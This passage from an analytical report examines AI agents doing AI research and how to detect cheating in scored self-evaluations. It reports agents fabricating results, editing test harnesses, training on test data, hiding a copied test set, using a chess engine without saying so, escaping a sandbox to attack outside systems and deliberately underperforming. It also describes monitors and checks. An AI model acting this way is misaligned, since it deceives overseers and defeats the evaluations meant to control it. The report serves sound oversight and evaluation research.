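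"Claim" is slightly too strong, since Owen and Bye say the write-ups left things out rather than stating direct falsehoods. They also can't tell how much was intentional cheating and how much was confusion. Either way, a person has to check every result. Rerunning the old technique as many times as the new one would have removed most of the unfair advantage, but someone can only ask for that if they know about the reruns.

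### Two unpublished papers

InnovationEval gave agents a score to improve, but in much of research, deciding what to measure is part of the job. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on this kind of research with a method they call shadow evaluation. An agent works on the central question of a finished but unpublished paper without seeing the paper, and the paper's authors grade its work as they would a conference submission. Because the paper is unpublished, the agent can't have learned the answer in training or find it online.

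The two papers were submissions to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine learning conference. The Personas paper is about how the personas of language models are structured and how well people can control them. The TabPFN paper is about models that make predictions from tables of data. Its goal is to find a way to detect when the data has changed too much for the predictions to be reliable.

The agent was Claude Opus 4.8 at extra-high reasoning, running in a scaffold called OpenClaw. For each paper, it had six days, $3,000 of model use and a budget for renting GPUs. It could send drafts to three outside AI reviewers and to a subagent, a helper agent that saw only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form.

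| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Model budget used | $1,130 of $3,000 | $1,235 of $3,000 |
| GPU budget used | $392 of $500 | $69 of $100 |
| Subagent's last verdict | Weak reject | Weak reject |
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | Accept | Accept |
| Human expert's verdict | Reject (2 out of 6) | Strong reject (1 out of 6) |

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. They solved every technical problem themselves except a bug in OpenClaw, which the researchers had to fix. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made a forecast on this had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. Both experts also found the agents' opening hypotheses similar to their own early ideas.

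The research went wrong in five ways. The agents misjudged what a publishable result requires. They rejected promising hypotheses after testing them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, then presented the negative results as substantial findings. The TabPFN agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, the expert who graded it, called this "a huge leap".

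Criticism didn't lead to better experiments. The subagent raised many of the faults that the experts later found, such as the hand-picked data, but listed them among dozens of minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. David Africa, who graded the Personas paper, said that each time the agent discarded a hypothesis, its next one was less interesting.

The agents also failed to start again when an approach wasn't working. The TabPFN agent tried and rejected six approaches in the first 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left, but it didn't look for another approach and instead wrote a paper arguing that what it had failed to build was impossible. The Personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five.

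Neither agent used its resources well, although both could check their remaining time and money at any moment. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again, whereas a person would probably have kept working.

The agents lost track of their instructions as the days passed. Both papers ran over the NeurIPS page limit, which alone would have disqualified them. One agent never used the paid review it had been told to get.

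The agents were fairly honest about this. Their completion reports included the subagent's "weak reject" verdict, and their code reproduced the results in the papers. Subagents misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case. Kirgis and colleagues found no hidden or misrepresented experiments, though both agents gave too much weight to the one lenient outside reviewer and cited its acceptance in their final reports. The contrast with InnovationEval may come from the task. An agent trying to raise a score can gain from a lucky rerun, while an agent facing a reviewer who looks for unsupported claims has a reason to be cautious. This explanation is only a guess, because the two trials also used different models.

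### How much two rejections prove

Two papers are far too few to estimate a success rate. Before the trial, 12 collaborators gave a median forecast of 30% that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak accept. If that was the true chance for each paper, both would fail 49% of the time, so the rejections are hardly evidence against the forecast. The logs are better evidence because they record hundreds of decisions and show the same mistakes in both runs.

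The graders had also spent months on the same questions, so they may have preferred their own approach, and they knew that an AI had written the papers. Stephan Rabanser, a member of the core research team, is a co-author of the TabPFN paper. Some of the team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence, and Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that this could have affected how they designed the study and interpreted the results. A blind comparison would be more convincing, with other experts grading the agent's paper alongside one that a human researcher had written on the same question in six days.

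Still, some of the faults don't depend on the graders' taste. The length of a paper is a fact, and so is an unspent budget. The subagent, which had no approach of its own to defend, never accepted a draft either. (It might have rejected good papers too, since the trial had none to test it on.)

A better scaffold might have helped. OpenClaw crashed 14 times in the TabPFN run and five times in the other run, and the agent lost part of its context each time. To test this, the researchers repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. Sol found a more realistic dataset but otherwise made many of the same mistakes. It also managed its budget badly, but in the opposite way, using up the $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left.

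When asked to improve the OpenClaw scaffold after early test runs, Claude Fable 5 made sweeping changes based on a single example and didn't fix the main problems. This is a small case, but it gives developers a direct reason to be cautious about having models diagnose their own failures.

Fable 5 did none of the research in these trials because Anthropic had deliberately limited its ability to do frontier AI research. If Owen and Bye tested it with the same limits, its poor result in InnovationEval may understate how useful it can be to Anthropic's staff.

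### Papers that read better than the research behind them

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, studied many more papers in less depth. They gave Claude Code (running Opus 4.6), Codex (GPT-5.4) and Kimi Code (K2.5) 13 areas of computer science and let them choose their own research questions. Each agent made three attempts per area, producing 117 papers in total at about $9 each.

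The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, one of the tools in the shadow evaluations, read only the papers. It gave Claude Code's papers an average score of 5.45 on a ten-point scale, about the same as the 5.42 average for human submissions to ICLR 2025, another leading conference.

The three agents then reviewed all the papers again with access to the code, data and logs, and the researchers inspected every paper by hand. The table shows the averages for each agent's papers and the percentage of those papers with each fault.

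| | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the paper alone | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Score with code and logs | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Results or methods that don't match the files | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| False or inaccurate references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Too little evidence | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Planned experiments missing or changed | 18% | 21% | 33% |

Zhang and colleagues describe three kinds of failure. One is fabrication, such as reporting a comparison with a method that the agent never ran. Another is an underpowered experiment, such as using one small dataset when the claim needs several. The third is a mismatch between the plan and the work, such as leaving a planned test out of the code. A careful reader could spot an underpowered experiment from the paper alone, but the reviewer that saw only the paper often rewarded a modest, honest-sounding study anyway.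 The other two failures usually can't be detected without the files.

The scores fell by 0.4 to 0.9 points when reviewers saw the files. The drop probably understates the problem, because the agents were reviewing their own and one another's papers, and Zhang and colleagues found that both kinds of review were too generous compared with people's. They judged that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading conference.

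The automated reviewer that saw only the papers was also weak at judging human work. On average, human reviewers had scored the accepted ICLR papers 1.52 points higher than the rejected ones, while the automated reviewer scored them only 0.25 points higher. An average score near the human one is therefore weak evidence of whether a paper deserves acceptance.

Codex's papers had the fewest false results but often too little evidence, because Codex called many of them pilot studies and promised less. When the researchers reran Codex on faster chips, its average review score fell from 4.51 to 4.26.

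The models in that study are old by late 2026, but the problem persists. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) reports a December study of 135 papers written by nine agents. Reviewers found integrity defects in 114, and only three agents produced a paper that passed the integrity review.

Better checking may reduce such errors. In the experiment Maier describes, 936 research agents recorded which output file each of their 1.92 million published figures came from. Automated reviewers are improving as well. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested how many errors models find in policy research. On papers with a single error each, the detection rate rose from about 30% for the earliest reasoning models to 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. That figure doesn't count false alarms. It also doesn't measure whether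 a model knows what to do about a criticism, which was harder for the agents in the shadow evaluations.

### Tasks that a program can score

Agents do much better when they start with a clear goal and a program that measures progress toward it. Kirgis and colleagues list several cases where agents beat human experts, including speeding up the training of a small language model and using weaker models to train a stronger one. OpenAI's 20% saving from rewritten kernels is a commercial example.

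A controlled pilot gives a rough measure of how much newer models help people with AI research. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot covers one task and compares only the two models, so it doesn't show how much either helps compared with no AI.

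One reason for the difference is that a quick, automatic score lets an agent make up for poor judgement by trying more ideas. Suppose one idea in 50 works. An agent that can test 200 ideas has a 98% chance of finding at least one that works, even if it picks them blindly. If each test needs a day of an expert's attention and the expert has ten days, the chance is 18%, so the agent's choice of ideas matters much more.

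Developers can also use automatic scores as rewards in training, so models get a lot of practice at tasks that can be scored this way. Nobody has an equally reliable reward for choosing a good research question, though Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a trustworthy AI reviewer could supply one. In mathematics, by contrast, a proof may need an original idea, but a program can check the finished proof. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, note how quickly AI is now solving very hard open problems in mathematics. Models may therefore be limited less by a lack of originality than by the lack of a way to tell which of their original ideas are good.

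InnovationEval shows that a score alone isn't enough. Each idea in it required a training run. If a run takes 50 GPU-hours, a budget of 3,000 GPU-hours allows only 60 runs, and small gains are hard to distinguish from luck.

Papailiopoulos (2026) found in *Fork-and-Flush* that separate runs of the same agent on the same task often level off at very different scores and stay there, even with much more computing time. His remedy is to copy the agent's files into several parallel runs at regular intervals, clear the conversation in each, let them all work for a while, and continue from the one with the highest score. Across 13 long research and engineering tasks, this raised the average score, adjusted for each task's range, by 66% over a single run and by 44% over the best of several independent runs, with the same amount of computing for all three methods.

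That result suggests a partial fix for the agents' failure to start over in the shadow evaluations. They could have launched subagents that knew nothing of the failed approaches, but they rarely did. A scaffold can force a fresh start, but it still needs a way to choose among the results, and an open-ended project has no score for comparing them.

Public benchmarks are moving toward harder tasks. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) describes a November test that gave agents 12 hours and Nvidia H100 chips to work on 25 machine learning research challenges. The agents had to develop their own experiments and measures of success, and all five models fell below the target. OpenRSI, which released a preview of its benchmark in September, instead uses fixed scoring programs and compares agents' results with those of the human recipes they start from. Its sample pre-training task needs 18,432 H100-hours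 per run, about six times an agent's entire budget in InnovationEval. At an assumed $2.50 per H100-hour, one run would cost about $46,000, so few outside groups could afford to repeat it.

### How much of the work the trials cover

Each of these tests covers only part of what an AI company's researchers do. To show the gaps, Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a list of more than sixty tasks in six categories, modelled on a US database that breaks occupations into tasks. The "Run" category includes watching training runs for problems, keeping large clusters of chips working, and keeping the service reliable for users.

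The table compares the trials on eight jobs, the last three from that category.

| Job | Speed-up tasks with a fixed score | InnovationEval | Shadow evaluations | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the question | No | No | No | Yes |
| Choose the measure of success | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Devise a method and write the code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Run small experiments | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
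| Write up the findings | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Watch a large training run | No | No | No | No |
| Keep a large cluster healthy | No | No | No | No |
| Keep a public service reliable | No | No | No | No |

Most of the evidence on the last three jobs, such as OpenAI's account of Codex monitoring a training run, comes from developers. Models may already do these jobs fairly well, so public trials could be missing strengths as well as weaknesses.

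Epoch AI also rates how far current models automate each task, from 0 (no use) to 5 (little or no human involvement). At 3 the model does large parts of the task under close direction, and at 4 it completes most of the task while a person supervises and corrects it. InnovationEval and the shadow evaluations test for a 5, so an agent that fails them could still deserve a 3 or a 4. If Nguyen had checked on the TabPFN agent after 14 hours and told it to use real data, the project might have gone very differently.

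Such a list could provide two measures, the share of tasks that models have automated and how much faster researchers do each task with a model's help. Both would be more direct than the usual substitutes, such as the growth of computing power or METR's "time horizon", the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Epoch AI points out that the tasks used to measure the time horizon leave out much of the messiness of real research, such as coordinating five projects at once.

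The share of tasks automated can also be misleading. If models automate 50 of 60 tasks but the other ten take up half of researchers' time, the share is 83% but half the work remains. The ratings are also Epoch AI's own judgements. The list describes how people do research today, and models might make progress without doing some of the tasks.

### Faster engineering and the limits of judgement

The argument that engineering gains alone could greatly speed up AI research is based on how much of the work is engineering. Anthropic describes progress as scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which fits the tasks that agents do best. Epoch AI adds that rapid acceleration could begin well before full automation, because models would already be helping researchers substantially. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the skills they tested may not be the ones that hold back progress.

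Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, expect quick gains in areas such as efficiency, where a program can measure success, but doubt that these will produce explosive progress. They appeal to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about speeding up part of a job. If agents make a share p of the work s times faster, the whole job speeds up by

1/((1 − p) + p/s)

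If agents did half the work of a research project 100 times faster, the whole project would go only about twice as fast. If they did 80% of the work at that speed, it would go 4.8 times as fast, and at 95%, about 17 times. The work left to people, such as choosing questions or waiting for experiments, soon takes up most of the time.

The formula assumes that the slow part stays the same size. Cheaper engineering could shrink it, because researchers who can test every idea have less need to choose well among them. This is plausible for code and small experiments, but much less so for large training runs, where the cost is mainly chips and electricity and a team can afford only a few attempts.

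Public evidence so far gives limited support to the engineering view. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found that the rate of new discoveries had risen sharply for software vulnerabilities and somewhat for mathematics. It found no dramatic acceleration in optimisations, the kind of discovery that would make AI systems cheaper or faster. However, the data ran only to August, and companies may keep their best optimisations secret.

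Judgement may not remain the limit for long. Hall and Myers cite an analysis claiming that models' ability to direct their own research has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds that of human experts. In their own test, in political economy, the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. Maier similarly reports that the 936 agents were good at checking results but produced few new ideas. Owen and Bye think AI is still far from automating AI research, but say that recent models do far better on their test than models would have a year earlier.

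## Cheating and leaked answers in scored runs, and how to check for them

An agent working towards a score can sometimes raise it without doing the task. If the job is to make a program pass its tests, the agent can write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs, or edit the tests, instead of repairing the program. AI researchers call such shortcuts reward hacking. Developers often train models by rewarding every pass, so a model that finds a shortcut during training learns to use it again.

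Poolside, an AI company, caught one of its own models cheating on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, describes a training run in which the model's score jumped 20% over a weekend to about 64%. That would have put it ahead of much larger models, but its scores on other benchmarks showed no such jump. The team soon found that the task files still contained each project's version history, which included the answers.

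NIST, the US government's standards institute, calls it "solution contamination" when an agent solves a task with information that the test's designers did not intend it to have, and that it would not have in the real setting the test imitates. One example is finding the benchmark's answers online, as some agents did in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's runs. Reading a library's documentation doesn't count, because an engineer would do that too.

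An agent that evaluates itself often has more access than Poolside's model did, because the answer key and scoring code may be on the same computer as the harness it runs. A successful cheat raises the score just as a lenient grader's false pass does. If a model can honestly pass 60% of the tasks, cheating on 4% of the remaining tasks adds 1.6 points, and cheating on 60% of them adds 24. A higher reasoning setting can also show a false gain over a lower one if the model finds more shortcuts when it has more time.

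Whether a model cheats also depends on its instructions and the other agents around it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six models and 20,111 agents. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated without having seen another agent do it. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. A team of agents that shares its logs should therefore delete rejected cheats from them, because agents can still copy a cheat that is labeled "rejected".

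### Mistakes, loopholes and deception

An agent may train a model on test questions because someone stored them in a file called "train". It may use a tool that the rules never mentioned. Or it may knowingly break a rule and hide it. The score is equally wrong in each case, but the remedies differ. Clearer labels and rules can prevent mistakes and close loopholes, but an agent that hides what it did may not follow a clearer rule, and its own report is weak evidence of what it did.

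Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, tested how a prompt's wording affects whether a model uses a chess engine. The prompt told GPT-6 Astra that it was being evaluated on "your ability to play chess" against a top chess program, and Astra could access an engine. It used the engine in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, and never disclosed this in its final output. Hoang then added a definition of "your own ability" as what the model could work out for itself. Astra played five more games without the engine and lost. Five games are few, but chance can't plausibly explain a change from 20 out of 20 to 0 out of 5. The first prompt was ambiguous, but Astra's silence is harder to excuse because anyone who read only its report would have thought it had played unaided.

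UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) defines cheating as any out-of-scope or forbidden action that reaches the goal by a route the task should not permit, regardless of intent. Every model UK AISI examined on its cybersecurity tasks sometimes tried to cheat. Some searched the internet for solutions, and some attacked computers outside the test, including the one they were running on. When UK AISI asked them afterwards, the models did not reliably admit what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time.

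UK AISI thinks some of those answers may reflect genuine misunderstanding. Misunderstanding can't explain all of them, because The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns in its reasoning about prohibited actions and then carried them out. Active concealment seems to be rarer. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* counts 25 cases that combined overreach with deception, and only 5 in which the agent took steps that could have fooled its user even on closer review.

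### Gray Swan's tracker

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. An agent counts as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

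The table gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios, for 9 of the 20 models.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The order of the best models is uncertain. The 95% interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, and with only 25 scenarios, a single scenario can noticeably change a low score. The gap between 4% and 60% is far too large to be due to chance.

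An agent can count as cheating without hiding anything, so these rates mix carelessness and exploited loopholes with deception. Gray Swan sensibly keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data, but this prevents outsiders from checking whether any of the rules were as ambiguous as the one in Hoang's first prompt. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and sells private evaluations to AI developers.

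These rates probably overstate how often an agent cheats in everyday use. The tasks may look ordinary, but a test of cheating has to offer a way to cheat, and most real tasks probably offer fewer. If one real task in twenty has a comparable shortcut, a model with a rate of 62.8% would cheat on about 3% of its tasks, and one with a rate of 0.8% on about one in 2,500. A self-evaluation is closer to Gray Swan's scenarios than to everyday use, because nearly every task has a shortcut when the answers are on the same disk.

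User reports confirm that models cheat outside tests, but they can't be used to estimate how often. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about misbehaving agents. A language model sorted the complaints into categories, labelling 217 (6.0%) as reward hacking and 45 (1.2%) as tampering with tests. Nobody verified the complaints or knows how many sessions went without trouble, and users can't report cheating they didn't notice.

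In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) reports the argument that small cheats are a warning about how models may behave when more is at stake. Some evidence supports this. Faisal mentions research Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously.

### PostTrainBench

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) is closer to model development. It gave each agent a small base model (one without any post-training), a benchmark, one H100 chip, internet access and ten hours. The agent had to find its own data, write its own training code and train the model to score as high as possible on that benchmark. Four base models and seven benchmarks made 28 combinations. The agents could use any method, but they could not train on the test questions, change the evaluation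 harness or substitute another model.

Claude Opus 4.6 did best, averaging 23.2%. The base models averaged 7.5% before post-training, and their developers' official post-trained versions averaged 51.1%. Agents did better on narrow targets. On BFCL, a tool-calling test, GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought Google's Gemma 3 4B to 89%, compared with 67% for Google's own version.

Rank and colleagues also found many violations. The table lists some with a likely explanation for each, though the logs aren't enough to establish what an agent intended.

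| What the agent did | Agent | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on BFCL test questions stored under the label "train" | GPT-5.1 Codex Max | Mistake |
| Used an API key to generate training data, hours after noting that this was forbidden | GPT-5.1 Codex Max | The rule had probably dropped out of its context |
| Studied its failures on numbered test questions and wrote training data to match | Claude Opus 4.6 | Exploited loophole |
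| Trained on all 448 GPQA questions, ten times over, with a comment in the code about overfitting | MiniMax M2.5 | Open violation |
| Handed in the official post-trained model when its own training failed, and explained this in the code | Kimi K2.5 | Open violation |
| Copied test problems into its training data and renamed the functions | Claude Opus 4.6 | Probable concealment |

In an earlier version of the test, with simpler instructions, an agent running in Codex edited the Inspect harness code to inflate its scores. Rank and colleagues then made the rules more explicit and had a language model judge examine each run's code, training scripts and data. Any run the judge flagged received the untrained model's score, so an agent's published average depends partly on how often the judge flagged its runs.

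The judge raised 23 flags against five of the agents added later. Opus 4.6 received 12 of them in 84 runs, and eight of those concerned HumanEval, which accounted for only 12 of its runs. Three of those 12 runs used the base model SmolLM3, and none of the eight flags concerned them. If each flag belongs to a different run, Opus 4.6 broke the rules in eight of the other nine HumanEval runs.

Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat, noting that the best agent also cheated most often. Their results offer little support for this, since Gemini 3.1 Pro came second, at 21.6%, and was never flagged for cheating. UK AISI also found no clear trend between capability and attempted cheating on its tasks, and thinks that the details of a model's training matter a good deal.

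Rank and colleagues acknowledge that the judge can also make mistakes, both by missing violations and by flagging legitimate runs. A missed violation could affect their most striking result, the 89% on BFCL, because the agent behind it trained three of the four base models on BFCL's test questions. Under the scoring rule, the 89% should come from a run that the judge passed, but one missed violation would be enough to produce it.

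The scores have risen since. A later conference version of *PostTrainBench* gives 27.9% for the best agent, still well below the 51.1% for the official models. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) runs the benchmark with newer agents, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and with systems built specially for post-training. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes several such systems, including DataMaster, which organises alternative ways of preparing the data in a tree and records what it learns from each. In July, OpenAI reported scores of up to 51.5% on a reduced "Lite" version, but these may not be comparable with scores on the full benchmark. As more teams design systems to do well on the same seven public benchmarks, some of the gains will come from fitting those benchmarks, even if no agent breaks a rule.

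### Scores that are too low

A model could also deliberately score below its ability, for example because a high score would lead its developer to restrict it, or it could behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Rank and colleagues cite Gasteiger and colleagues (2025), who showed that models can hold back in machine learning experiments without simple monitors detecting it. A model that runs its own test could therefore raise or lower its score. The score alone is not enough to detect deliberate underperformance, which looks the same as lack of ability. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens in self-evaluations.

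### What each check catches and misses

Keeping the scoring code where the agent can't change it prevents the simplest kind of tampering. The agent saves its answers, and a clean copy of the scorer grades them on another machine. This takes some engineering time, and little else if the harness already stores the answers. It would not have helped Poolside, because the scorer was working correctly and the model had looked up the answers.

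Isolation can also fail. UK AISI once accidentally made a task unsolvable by misconfiguring it, and the model under test ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage. Faisal describes a worse case from July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark escaped from an offline sandbox and attacked Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

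A holdout set catches an agent that has trained on the test questions or memorised them, because its score will drop on tasks it has never seen. The tasks have to be private. PostTrainBench graded each finished model on test questions that were off limits for training, but the questions were public and the agents downloaded them. Even a private holdout set misses some cheating. The official model that Kimi K2.5 submitted, for example, would have done well on hidden questions too. Writing new private tasks is also expensive.

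The tester knows the result of a planted task in advance. UK AISI's misconfigured task was an accidental example. It was impossible, so any pass had to come from cheating or a broken scorer. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) instead plants shortcuts in Terminal-Bench tasks. The environment automatically detects when an agent uses one, so no person or model has to judge whether the agent cheated.

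A few planted tasks can easily miss an agent that rarely cheats. If an agent cheats on 4% of planted tasks, ten of them have about a one-in-three chance of exposing it, and about 75 are needed for a 95% chance. Planted tasks also take up part of the run without measuring ability, and they may not resemble the shortcut that the agent finds.

Some tasks allow an easier check for cheating. *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard* tests whether models can work out a rule from examples. A model might write that plants with purple leaves are toxic, or it might just list plant 1 as toxic and plant 2 as safe, and a simple scorer would pass both. Renaming the plants and scoring the answer again exposes the list, because only the rule still works.

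Reviewing the run logs is the most general check, because it can reveal a kind of cheating that nobody expected, but it is slow. At 15 minutes per log, a person would need 21 hours to review the 84 runs of Opus 4.6 on PostTrainBench. A language model can search the logs first, but UK AISI revised its monitor several times and still treats the resulting counts of cheating as minimums. NIST had people confirm each successful cheat that its search tool found, though the tool may have missed others. Reviewers need to read what the agent did as well as its written reasoning, because models in UK AISI's tests often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. It makes sense for reviewers with limited time to start with the passes, because any successful cheating will be among them.

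*Documented AI Agent Incidents* concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case it collected, because none of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs. However, the collection can only include incidents that someone discovered, so it might be missing cases where an agent did erase the evidence.

A repeat run by someone else catches a result that depended on luck, an altered scorer or something peculiar to the first machine, but not a fault that both runs share. Anyone who had repeated Poolside's test with the same task files would have got the same inflated score, and only comparison with other benchmarks revealed the problem. Repeating all 28 combinations of PostTrainBench with Opus 4.6 would cost roughly $1,500, about half for the use of the model and half for the chip. Rank and colleagues ran many of their agents only once because of the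 expense.

### Outside evaluators and the Illinois audits

Some outside evaluators already check for cheating routinely. UK AISI reads logs by hand for every capability evaluation it publishes and reports that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheat has affected its published results. It also says that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, and that faster release schedules may leave evaluators too little time to check.

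Epoch AI audits some benchmarks by checking whether their tasks and answer keys are sound, which can uncover faults that would affect every run. But it doesn't rerun every evaluation whose scores it publishes. The scores on its *PostTrainBench* page come from the benchmark's public leaderboard, so a match between the two doesn't independently confirm a score.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The requirement covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report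 within 30 days of receiving it.

The audit checks compliance, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains. Each company must publish a framework describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The auditor must check whether the company has met the Act's requirements for the framework, including the duty to follow it, but does not have to repeat any tests.

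The Act also has no rule about who or what runs an evaluation. A developer may let a model run and grade its own safety tests without disclosing it, although the developer must summarise how far outside evaluators were involved. The law can still apply to such tests indirectly. If a company commits in its framework to having people check any test a model runs on itself, the auditor can find out whether they did. The framework also has to cover the risk that a model circumvents oversight inside the company, which could include tampering with its own safety test. The audit normally wouldn't cover a coding score that a model gave itself for a launch post.
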